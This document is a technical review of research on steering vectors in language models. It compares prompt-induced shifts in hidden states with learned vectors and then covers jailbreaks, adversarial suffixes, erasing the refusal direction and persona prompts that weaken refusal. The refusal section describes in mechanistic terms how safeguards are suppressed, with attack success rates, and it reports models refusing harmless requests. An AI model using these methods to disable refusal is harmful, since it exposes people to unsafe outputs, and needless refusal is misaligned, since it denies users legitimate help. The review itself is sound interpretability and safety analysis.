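The low cosines between the two all-layer models are harder to explain, since both models add a vector at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that they trained all the layers' vectors together, so each vector was also trained for its effect on later layers. The vectors added at one layer can therefore differ even when the total shifts are similar. Suppose two models have each shifted a hidden state by a total length of 10, and the two shifts differ by 2, which gives a cosine of 0.98. If each model adds a vector of length 1 at the next layer, those two vectors could point in opposite directions and the total shifts would still be similar,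 because the added vectors are small compared with the totals.

A low cosine between two learned vectors is weak evidence that the resulting hidden states differ. It would be better to compare the shifts in hidden states directly, after deciding whether to use a prompt's total shift or only one layer's contribution.

### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes a stronger claim, which is that vectors with very different directions can have the same effect even when an experimenter adds them at the same layer. The argument starts from an approximation. If a steering vector is small enough, the change it causes in the logits is roughly linear:

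change in logits ≈ αJv

J is a matrix, the Jacobian, that contains the sensitivity of every logit to every number in the hidden state. Suppose there is a vector v₀ to which no logit responds, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing in the output. If v has length 1 and v₀ is at right angles to it with length 3, the cosine between v and v + v₀ is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Yet the two vectors have the same effect. Since v₀ can have any length, the cosine can be as close to zero as one likes.

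How far this applies to real models depends on how many such directions there are. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per hidden-state dimension. It has far more rows than columns, so there may be no direction that leaves every logit unchanged. The paper argues that many directions have almost no effect, because hidden states vary in only a small number of dimensions. But directions in which hidden states seldom vary could still affect later layers, and the paper acknowledges that it hasn't verified the connection. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ might have no effect on one question and a large effect on another.

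The experiments, which cover five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, are suggestive but not conclusive. For each trait, the paper compares the difference in means with the first principal component of the same hidden states, the direction along which they vary most. The cosines between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of the steered replies differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This could be because the vectors are equivalent, or because neither changed the trait much at the strength used.

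In a second test, adding a random direction of length 1 to the steering vector also made little difference to trait scores. This would be expected if the steering vector were much longer than 1. With a vector of length 5, for example, the cosine between the original and the altered vector would be 0.98.

When the added direction was as long as the steering vector, it changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering itself did, so such directions clearly affect later layers. The change was 27% to 53% smaller than when a random vector replaced the steering vector, a difference the paper stresses. Replacement is expected to cause a larger change, because replacing a vector with an unrelated one of the same length moves the hidden state about 1.4 times as far as adding one does, and also removes the effect of steering.

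These weaknesses don't affect the mathematical point that an experimenter can't infer from a vector's effect on behaviour that the model itself uses that direction. Braun and colleagues' seven prompt types are better evidence that this matters in practice, because the vectors from those prompts did have measurable effects on average.

Two vectors with a high cosine similarity may still produce different behaviour if later layers are especially sensitive to the difference between them. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.95 differ by a vector of length 3.2.

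### What a low cosine rules out

If a prompt's shift has a low cosine with a steering vector, no steering coefficient can make the vector reproduce that shift. The best coefficient matches the part of the shift along the vector and leaves the rest, so the smallest possible relative error is

√(1 − cosine²)

Suppose a steering vector is scaled to match, as closely as possible, the shift that a prompt causes in one token's hidden state at one layer. The remaining error, as a fraction of the shift's length, is √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between the vector and the shift. For a cosine of 0.25 the error is 0.97, barely better than the error of 1 without steering, and for a cosine of 0.9 it is still 0.44. A low cosine therefore rules out the claim that the prompt mostly moves that token's hidden state along that vector at that layer.

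Even when the shift a prompt causes has a low cosine with a steering vector, the prompt may still work through the small component they share. Suppose a prompt shifts a hidden state by 40 and the cosine with the steering vector is 0.1. The component along the vector accounts for only 1% of the squared length of the shift, but the prompt has still moved the state by 4 in that direction. If adding a vector of length 4 is enough to produce the behaviour, the prompt moves the state as far in that direction as steering does. The other 99% may concern the topic, the format or the presence of an instruction, or it may contain the real cause. The cosine can't distinguish between these cases.

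Removing the component that two steering vectors share can show whether it contributes to their effect, which cosine similarity cannot show. *Where Steering Signals Come From* takes steering vectors extracted from prompts with answers and removes their component along another steering direction, found just before the answer. The success rate fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma, from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama and from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen. The shared component therefore caused part of the effect, but the remainder kept more than half of the original success rate in all three models.

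The activation capping by Lu and colleagues came close to doing the same for a prompt. A complete test would remove exactly the movement that the prompt causes along the steering vector, and would repeat this with a vector for an unrelated trait as a control. If the behaviour disappears only in the first case, the prompt's effect depended on that direction, even if the cosine was low. If the behaviour persists, the prompt can produce it without that direction.

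## Whether a prompt shifts every input by the same amount

Constant steering adds the same vector to the hidden states for every input. If changing the instruction also shifts every input's hidden states by the same amount, one vector can replace the new instruction. If the shift depends on the input, a vector averaged over many inputs matches the instruction's effect only on average. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's effect varies between the tokens of a reply. At a fixed position, such as the last token of the prompt, the effect could still be constant across inputs.

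The arithmetic of attention suggests that it won't be. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) works out what one attention head produces when extra tokens precede a text:

new output = (1 − λ) × original output + λ × output from the extra tokens alone

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the extra tokens, and it depends on the text. The derivation is for prefixes of learned vectors, but the algebra also applies to the words of an instruction. The derivation leaves out the instruction's effect on the keys and values of the text itself, which begins at the second layer.

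If λ is 0.2 for every text and the extra tokens always contribute the same vector, the outputs for any two texts end up 20% closer together, and all the outputs otherwise shift by the same vector. If λ is 0.1 for one text and 0.5 for another, the instruction moves the two outputs by different amounts. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), λ tends to shrink as the text gets longer relative to the prefix. An instruction should therefore change a head's output less when it precedes a long document than when it precedes a short question.

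### The same items under two instructions

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (June 2026), Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how far a whole model departs from a constant shift. They gave a model the same texts or images under two instructions and looked for the simplest rule that turns one set of hidden states into the other. They used three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B).

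The six datasets each have between 1,000 and 1,920 items. One contains 30 short stories for each combination of eight topics and eight emotions. For this dataset, instruction A is "What topic is this text about?" and instruction B is "What emotion does this text express?" The other five cover writing styles, numbers in sentences, emotions evoked by pictures, artistic styles, and people in photographs.

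At every layer, Cheng and Kriegeskorte recorded the hidden state at the last token of the input, just before the model answers. They fitted five kinds of map from an item's state under A, called x here, to its state under B. They fitted each map on 80% of the items and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this five times so that every item was in the test set once.

| Map | Predicted state under B | What the map can do |
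|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | Move all items by the same vector |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | m + c(x − a)Q | Also turn or mirror the whole set and change its size |
| Scaling by axis | m + (x − a)QD | Also stretch each coordinate by its own factor |
| General linear map with a shift | m + (x − a)M | Also mix coordinates and stretch in any direction |
| Nonlinear map | m + g(x − a) | Also bend the set |

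In these formulas, a is the average state under A, m is the average state under B, and b is m − a. Q is a rotation or reflection, c is a positive number, D holds one scaling factor per coordinate, M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network.

Each map uses the same fitted parameters for every item, but only the shift moves every item's hidden state by the same vector. That vector, b, is the difference between the mean hidden states under the two prompts, so adding it is the usual form of constant steering.

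The score for a map is the share of the change that it explains:

explained share = 1 − (squared error left by the map) / (squared distance between the A and B states)

A map scores 0 if it leaves the hidden states unchanged and 1 if it is perfect. Cheng and Kriegeskorte credit each map only with what it explains beyond the simpler maps.

### How much each map explains

The shift explained the largest share of the change. It dominated in early layers and remained substantial at all depths. The general linear map added the second-largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Scaling by axis and the nonlinear map added the least, in about equal amounts. Cheng and Kriegeskorte plot these shares by layer and report no overall percentages. The order was the same for all six kinds of instruction pair they tried, including pairs of yes/no questions and pairs in which instruction A, such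 as "What is the capital of France?", had nothing to do with the item.

The shift did best in early layers, where the instruction changed the hidden states least. The distance between the A and B states was 1% to 10% of the state's length in those layers, compared with roughly 30% to 100% in the last layers. One likely reason the shift did so well early is that the last token is the same for every item and its state carries little information about the item at that point, so the instruction has little to interact with. The more flexible maps contributed mainly in middle and late layers, and most in the final ones.

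In its early layers, OPT-2.7B relied less on the shift and more on rotation and scaling than Llama and Qwen did. Among the image models, BLIP-2 depended most on the shift in late layers.

The small contribution of the nonlinear map is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network g has a single hidden layer of 512 units, while a hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions. A network that narrow can't reproduce every general linear map, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte treat the share it explains as a lower bound. The experimenters also had only about 1,500 stories to fit the general linear map, whose matrix M contains about 16.8 million numbers. With more data, both maps might explain more of what the shift doesn't.

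### Why a shift can't regroup the items

Take two items with hidden states x and y, and add b to both:

(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y

Adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves the distance between every pair unchanged. Rotation with uniform scaling multiplies all distances by the same factor, so each state keeps the same nearest neighbour.

But instructions change which items are close together. When LLaVA-OneVision was asked how many people were in a photograph, photographs with similar numbers of people had similar hidden states. When it was asked whether there were any people at all, the hidden states didn't show this graded order. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how well the distances between items matched the differences between their correct answers to B, and how tightly items with the same answer clustered. Pooled over models and datasets, both measures rose with depth and were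 clearly higher under B than under A in the top layers.

Adding the same shift to every input can account for most of the change in the hidden states but none of this regrouping. Suppose the hidden states of a joyful story and a sad story, both about careers, are 2 apart when the model is asked for the topic. Asking about emotion instead moves both by 10 in a common direction. It also moves each one 5 away from the other, at right angles to the common shift, so they end up 12 apart. Each story's squared movement is 10² + 5² = 125. The common shift accounts for 100 of that, or 80%, and the other 20% accounts for all of the increase in distance between the stories.

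Scaling by axis recovered part of the arrangement under B, but it acts on individual coordinates of the hidden state, and emotion may not line up with any of them. If differences in emotion lie along (1, 1) and differences in topic along (1, −1), scaling the two coordinates by d₁ and d₂ turns these into (d₁, d₂) and (d₁, −d₂). These always have equal length, so no choice of factors makes emotion stand out more than topic. A general linear map can stretch one diagonal and shrink the other, and it was the first map to nearly recover the arrangement under B. The nonlinear map came slightly closer, but this was a smaller improvement than the general linear map had made.

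### Answers after replacing one hidden state

To test whether these maps matter for behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model under instruction A, replaced the hidden state at the last input token, at one layer, with a map's prediction for that item, and let the model continue. They used keyword lists to score whether the answer addressed B's question and whether it was correct. They also inserted the state that B itself produces for the item, to find the upper limit of what a replacement at that point can do.

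The shift alone moved the answers substantially towards those for B, and each more flexible map brought them closer. A shift can change answers without changing distances because later layers aren't linear. For example, suppose a later component replaces negative numbers with zero, and two images have the values −3 and −1 on the coordinate it reads. It outputs 0 for both. After a shift of 3, the values are 0 and 2. They are still 2 apart, but the component's outputs now differ.

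Sample answers from LLaVA-OneVision fit this explanation. Instruction A asked whether there were people in the image, and B asked how many. At layer 22 of 28, the shift gave the same count as B's own state for four of seven images. For two images without people, the model still answered "no" where B's state gave zero, and for the last image it answered two where B's state gave ten. The general linear map agreed with B's state on all seven. In all five sample answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model still gave a version of "yes, there are people in this image" after the shift, while the general linear map produced the number.

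The shift did much worse when instruction A was irrelevant. LLaVA-OneVision answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whatever the image. After the shift it gave a count, but the count was "two" for nearly every image, regardless of how many people it showed. Rotation with uniform scaling agreed with B's state on five of the seven images. Rotation can't create differences between images, so the hidden states after the question about France probably already differed according to the number of people, but in directions that later layers didn't use to produce a count. Later layers could also have gotten some of this information directly from the image tokens.

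These are only a few illustrative answers from two models, but they suggest that a steering vector works better when the existing prompt has already led the model to extract the relevant information. A vector that turns "are there people?" into "how many?" may fail on an unrelated prompt, even if the experimenter computes a new average shift for that prompt.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced the hidden state of only one token at one layer and left instruction A in the context, whereas an instruction can affect every later token at every layer. Even inserting the B state is therefore not equivalent to running the model under instruction B.

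### New wordings and new texts

A shift fitted to one pair of instructions might reflect their wording rather than their meaning. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested this by fitting the maps with three paraphrases of instruction B and scoring them against the hidden states for the original wording. In Llama-3-8B, on the stories, maps fitted with paraphrases did almost as well as those fitted with the original in all but the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, on artistic styles, they came close mainly in deeper layers. So the shift in early layers partly reflects the instruction's wording.

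They also fitted the maps on one dataset and applied them to another. If a change of instruction shifted every input equally, the shift would carry over in full. In the deeper layers of Llama-3-8B, a shift fitted on the emotional stories explained markedly less of the change when applied to passages in different writing styles, while the general linear map's share and the unexplained part both grew. Maps fitted on the writing styles carried over better to the stories. In LLaVA-OneVision, moving between two image datasets also left more of the change for the flexible maps to explain. The average shift therefore depends partly on which inputs are averaged.

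### Single words and numbers

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, asked a similar question about individual words. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that directed attention to, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. In 23 models without chat training, they measured how the hidden state at the word changed between templates.

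They conclude that context moves each concept differently and that no single direction dominates. The first principal component of the movements explained only 7% to 15% of their variance. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average movement first, so this figure leaves out any shift the movements share.

They also measured the mean squared angle between each word's movement and the average direction, which is more informative about the shared shift. It was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or typical angles of about 38° to 50°. Unrelated directions would give angles close to 90°. The measured angles have cosines of 0.79 and 0.65, so if all the movements were equally long, one constant shift would account for roughly 40% to 60% of their squared length. This agrees with Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding of a large common shift with a substantial remainder.

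The remainder depends partly on meaning. In the four models that Hu and colleagues examined most closely, concrete words stayed nearer the average direction than abstract ones (rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41), and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (−0.22 to −0.32). A vector averaged over many words should therefore fit "hammer" somewhat better than "justice", although correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained. Hu and colleagues describe steering with one vector as a useful approximation that discards this structured remainder.

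An earlier paper, *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), compared hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation for one task typically captured less than 20% of the variation for another. If changing the task had shifted every number's hidden state by the same amount, those directions would have stayed the same. Yet the tasks' hidden states were largely related by linear maps, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between the best-matching combinations of coordinates. This pattern was weaker for whether a number is odd or prime, which may require a nonlinear map. Nine numbers are a small sample for such flexible comparisons, but the result is consistent with the one on instructions.

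### Instructions and demonstrations

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested only instructions. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with demonstrations in models without chat training. The main task was to classify sentences as expressing joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. The instruction named the task and listed the five categories, and the demonstrations were labeled sentences.

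They measured manifold capacity, which is roughly the number of categories a linear classifier can separate per dimension of the space. A higher capacity means the categories are easier to separate. They computed it for the hidden states averaged over the sentence being classified and for the hidden state at the last token.

Demonstrations made the categories much easier to separate within the sentence's own tokens in early and middle layers, while the instruction hardly helped there. At the last token, the instruction improved separation from about layer 8 onwards, and demonstrations improved it further. For both kinds of prompt, much of the improvement came from each category's hidden states spreading over fewer dimensions. Adding the same shift to every point can't reduce the number of dimensions the points spread over, and neither can a rotation with uniform scaling, so neither kind of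 prompt acts only by shifting.

The sentence-level effect of demonstrations depended little on the task they demonstrated. It was nearly the same when Kirsanov and colleagues replaced the labels with letters or consistently swapped them, for instance labelling joyful sentences "Anger". Demonstrations of another task on similar sentences, such as naming the topic, also made the emotions easier to separate, but by less. At the last token in late layers, however, adding more demonstrations of the other task made the emotions harder to separate. By then, the model seems to discard information irrelevant to the current task.

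The models answered less accurately with five or fewer demonstrations than with the instruction, even though the demonstrations made the categories easier to separate at the last token. With exactly five, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the prompt contained, while the capacity barely changed. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute these failures to the final step, which converts the last hidden state into words. The categories were well separated, but not along the directions that this step uses.

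A steering vector recorded and added only at the last token can't directly reproduce the changes that demonstrations make to the tokens of the sentence being classified. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found a large common shift at the last token with instructions alone, but it may not extend to the sentence's tokens.

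## Whether prompts that change refusal move along the refusal direction

Refusal is a harder test of the shared-direction view than a trait like empathy. Persona vectors come from prompts that tell the model to show or avoid a trait, so agreement between prompts and vectors is built into the method. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, none of which includes an instruction to refuse or comply. Mishra and colleagues found no prompt that matched a state steered away from refusal, but a prompt could move the hidden state along the same direction without matching the steered state.

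### Extracting the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extracted a refusal direction from each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. For each layer and token, they subtracted the mean hidden state for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They tested the candidates on 64 other instructions and kept the one that best removed refusal when erased and best produced it when added, with little other effect on the model.

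To add the direction, they used ordinary constant steering at one layer. To erase it, they changed every hidden state at every layer to

h′ = h − (h · r)r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The new state has a projection of zero onto r and is otherwise the same.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Erasing the direction made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. They also refused harmless instructions when the direction was added. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

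The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model. Arditi and colleagues point out that it might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger, and later studies have tried to distinguish these possibilities.

### Prompts that suppress refusal

In the same paper, Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a harmful request to make a model answer it. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix.

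They also looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, these heads attended to the suffix instead of the harmful instruction and contributed less. The suffix therefore lowered the projection at least partly by drawing attention away from the text that normally raises it. Subtracting a steering vector also lowers the projection, but it doesn't change what those heads have already computed.

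That result came from one suffix in one small model. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a similar drop along the refusal direction at the last token for other refusal-suppressing prompts. They then fine-tuned models to refuse even while that direction was randomly erased at some layers and tokens, and the success rate of six attacks fell by about 95%. We would expect this if the attacks worked by suppressing the direction, but the training also taught the models to recover from replies that had begun harmfully, which could account for some of the improvement.

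A prompt can lower a hidden state's cosine with the refusal direction without reducing its projection onto that direction. Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and a projection of 6, for a cosine of 0.6. If a prompt adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to both the hidden state and the refusal direction, the projection stays at 6 but the cosine falls to 6/√200, or about 0.42. Random suffixes are a good control for this because they also add unrelated content.

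Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, covered many more kinds of prompt, though without that control. They combined 25 types of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) with 352 harmful requests and tested them on four chat models. For each model, they computed a harmfulness vector from the difference between its hidden states on harmful questions and on harmless rewrites of them, at the token that marks the end of the instruction. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity between the hidden state at that token and this vector. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

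The size of the drop in perceived harmfulness didn't predict which jailbreaks worked best. One type of jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B, though its drop was fairly small. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering perceived harmfulness may not be the only way a jailbreak succeeds, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

Despite its name, Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector is very close to Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. Both are computed by subtracting the model's hidden states on harmless requests from those on harmful requests, at a token after the instruction. Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis with a vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens and saw a similar but mostly weaker pattern.

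Ball and colleagues also averaged the shift that each type of jailbreak caused at the end of the instruction. The average shifts for different types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. When they subtracted one type's shift during a run, at most 14% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked on average, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector. Adding the shifts to plain harmful requests made the model more likely to comply. The average shift from one type of jailbreak can thus serve as a steering vector for refusal, even against other types. They didn't test whether the part these shifts share is the harmfulness vector.

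### Prompts that encourage refusal

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, studied safety prompts, which are system prompts that tell a model to avoid harmful content. They tested three safety prompts on eight chat models with 7 billion parameters each. Their 200 questions were in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, that used the same verb. For example, one question might be about constructing a false story and the other about constructing a bridge.

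The safety prompts moved the last input token's hidden state in similar directions, partly towards states in which the model refused more often. The prompts didn't noticeably improve the separation between harmful and harmless questions, which was already good. One model, openchat-3.5-1210, complied with 58% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt and 3% to 6% with one. Llama-2-chat complied with none either way, but it refused 4% of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 10% to 21% with one.

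*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found, using behaviour alone, that system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well their refusals distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. Shifting every request's hidden state by the same amount along the refusal direction would have this effect, because it would bring all requests closer to refusal without changing their order.

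However, Zheng and colleagues' refusal direction depends partly on the safety prompts, because they fitted it to the refusal rates of all the questions, including those with a safety prompt. The safety prompts raised refusal, so any consistent movement they caused in the hidden states would have shifted the fitted direction towards that movement. Projecting the movement onto a direction extracted without safety prompts would avoid this.

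Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence with a training experiment. They turned a safety prompt into soft tokens and adjusted them to move harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones the opposite way. Starting from Llama-2's official safety prompt, this cut compliance on a separate set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%. The training also rewarded separating the two kinds of question along a harmfulness direction, so movement along the refusal direction may not explain the whole drop.

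A system prompt can also make a model refuse after its refusal direction has been erased. Arditi and colleagues permanently erased the direction from Llama-2 7B and tested the model on 159 harmful requests. This attack succeeded on 79.9% of them without a system prompt, but on only 22.6% with the model's default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The guidelines should have made no difference if they worked only by moving hidden states along the erased direction.

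Some of these failures may have been poor answers rather than refusals, because the success rate counts only harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues also found that the wording of the system prompt didn't fully explain why Llama-2 was so much more sensitive to it than Qwen. Even so, a gap of more than 50 points suggests that Llama-2 has some other way to refuse.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing harmful content or declining a task that the model can't do, and finds that they differ. Erasing directions leaves other components of refusal in place. Yet steering along any of the 11 produces much the same trade-off between correct and excessive refusals, so we can't tell from the effect of steering which direction a prompt moves the hidden states along.

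### Recognising harm and refusing

Andy Zou and others had earlier found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness, which seemed to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' result with the suffix. Both results can be right if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing hidden states at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests had similar hidden states whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, hidden states grouped by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests that it would answer were closer to harmless ones. The difference in means gives a harmfulness direction at the first of these tokens and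 a refusal direction at the second.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Two steering vectors can therefore produce the same refusals but differ in how they affect the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful.

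The test has a weakness because the refusal direction seems to act by eliciting the tokens a model uses to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues explain in a LessWrong discussion of the work. "No" may be one of these tokens, in which case steering towards refusal would keep the answer at "No" even if it also made the model judge the request harmful. The change to "Certainly" is harder to explain this way, so the evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgement is stronger than the evidence that the refusal direction doesn't.

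The angle between the two directions varies. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in gpt-oss. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B they are closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in late layers.

Chua and colleagues then measured both projections for three types of successful jailbreak. The table shows the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27, before the reply and over its first tokens.

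| Type of prompt | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | High | High | High |
| Assigned persona | High | Low | High |
| Reworded request | Lower than for harmless requests | High | High |
| Request disguised as code | About the same as for harmless requests | About the same as for harmless requests | Moderate |

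All three types of prompt led to harmful answers, but only the persona prompts fit the simple account in which the model recognises the harm and the prompt switches off refusal. With reworded requests, the model complied even though its hidden states at this token projected strongly onto the refusal direction.

The pattern was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where persona prompts and reworded requests had moderate to high projections on both directions. Code-disguised requests again looked harmless. The three-way division may therefore be partly specific to Llama, but in both models jailbreaks with the same outcome can have different projections.

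The "during the reply" column uses new directions, computed from replies. The harmfulness direction is the average hidden state over harmful replies minus the average over harmless ones, and the refusal direction is the average over refusals minus the average over harmful replies. The high values suggest that the model represents content as harmful while writing it, even when it hadn't represented the request as harmful. But Chua and colleagues measured each type of prompt at the reply token where its signal peaked, which makes a return of the signal easier to find. In Qwen, the two directions also had a cosine of 0.69 at layer 27, so a rise along one will usually appear as a rise along the other.

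They also fine-tuned both models so that harmful requests and replies would produce high projections on both directions. In Llama, the success rate of reworded requests fell from 47% to 6%, but that of code-disguised requests fell only from 35% to 29%. They attribute the smaller drop to the code-disguised requests having almost no projection for the training to amplify. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the success rate of reworded requests about as much, to 4.7%, so the result isn't good evidence that the directions caused the improvement. The clearer benefit was fewer mistaken refusals, 3.5% compared with 23.9% on one test.

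### Personality-like system prompts

A system prompt can change refusal without mentioning safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the jailbreak text fixed and varied only the system prompt, using five prompts that each described a personality high in one of the Big Five traits. In Llama-2-7B, one attack succeeded on 2% of requests without a system prompt and on 58% with the conscientious personality.

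The personalities didn't make the models answer plain harmful requests, which succeeded 0% of the time in every condition. They changed how well a separate attack worked, but the conscientious personality made no difference to another attack on the same model. A fixed shift along one direction could produce this if only some attacks bring the model close to the point where it stops refusing, but the prompt and the attack may also interact in other ways.

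To analyze hidden states, Park and colleagues ran 50 harmful requests on Llama-2-13B, using one attack, under six conditions (the five personalities and no system prompt). They recorded the last input token's hidden state in each run. Across the six conditions, the mean projection onto what they call a refusal-related axis had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's success rate, which ranged from 6% for the agreeable personality to 38% for the open one.

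Park and colleagues didn't use Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction as the axis. They used the weights of a logistic regression classifier trained to distinguish successful from failed attacks in these same 300 runs. Training on the same runs makes a high correlation almost unavoidable. If the classifier worked perfectly and gave every success a projection of 1 and every failure a projection of 0, the mean projection in each condition would equal its success rate, and the correlation would be exactly 1, whatever the axis represented.

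They used cross-validation, which tests a classifier on runs left out of its training. But each request appeared in all six conditions, and they balanced the groups only by outcome, so versions of the same request could appear in both the training and test data. The classifier could therefore have learned which requests tend to succeed. Six conditions are also too few for a precise correlation, since a standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.94 over six points runs from about 0.54 to 0.99.

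Further checks gave similar correlations, 0.95 to 0.98 at three layers of the 13B model and 0.98 in Llama-2-7B. These correlations have the same built-in agreement, and their p-values are based on only five conditions. Ten paraphrases of each personality prompt gave similar projections in Llama-2-7B, so the projections don't depend only on the exact wording.

The most informative test used 15 role prompts shared online, such as tutors and engineers. The attack succeeded on 4% to 64% of requests, depending on the role. The axis learned from the personality prompts still distinguished successes from failures with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correlation between mean projection and success rate fell to 0.61, so the projection accounted for about 37% of the variation between roles. An axis trained on the role prompts themselves reached a correlation of 0.85. Some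 of what the classifier learns therefore carries over to new system prompts, and some seems specific to one style of prompt.

Park and colleagues' results show that the hidden state before a reply contains information about whether the model will comply. They don't claim that movement along the axis causes the attacks to succeed. No one has tested whether personality prompts move the hidden state along the direction that switches refusal. Projecting the same 300 states onto Arditi and colleagues' direction would be a simple first step.

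### Suppressing refusal with a different vector

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, suppressed refusal with a steering vector that overlaps only slightly with the refusal direction. Its cosine with that direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. They built the vector from hidden states at the token just before the reply, using system prompts that told the model to be compliant and opposite ones, so it is close to the average difference between the two kinds of prompt's effects at that token. Adding it at layer 20 cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, though 56% of the steered replies were degenerate rather than compliant.

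The compliance vector could work by cancelling the refusal direction, even though the cosine between them is only −0.18. Zhong and Li argue that it can't, because the two are so far from opposite. But they scaled the vectors to a common length and added the compliance vector with a coefficient of 3, which moves hidden states backwards along the refusal direction by 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 of that length. This may be enough to prevent refusal. When they added the refusal direction back at layers 22 and 24, refusals rose to 65.5%, which is compatible with cancellation.

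Zhong and Li also removed the hidden state's component along the compliance vector. Doing this at layer 20 restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, but they had added the vector at the same layer, so the removal undid the steering. They could have tested whether the small refusal component matters by removing it from the compliance vector before steering.

A similar experiment could test prompts directly by keeping a jailbreak in the context, raising the refusal projection to its value for the harmful request alone, and checking whether the model refuses again. If the persona prompts that Chua and colleagues studied in Llama work by lowering that projection, raising it should restore refusal. It should have little effect on the reworded requests, since their refusal projection was already high.

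## Whether steering works at the size of a prompt's own shift

Experimenters usually choose a steering coefficient by trial and error, so a steering vector could point the same way as a prompt's shift but work only because it is many times longer. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without the original demonstrations. If a function vector works by recreating the hidden state that correct demonstrations produce, copying that hidden state into another run should make the model perform the task, and so should adding the vector after shrinking it to the size of the change the demonstrations cause. Neither intervention worked in the two settings they tried.

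### Five changes to one hidden state

The task for Llama-3.1-8B was to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations followed by a new English word. In the correct prompts, the demonstrations paired each English word with its Spanish translation. The shuffled prompts used the same words but paired them wrongly, such as "dog" with "gato" (cat). The task for Qwen2.5-7B was to put verbs into the past tense.

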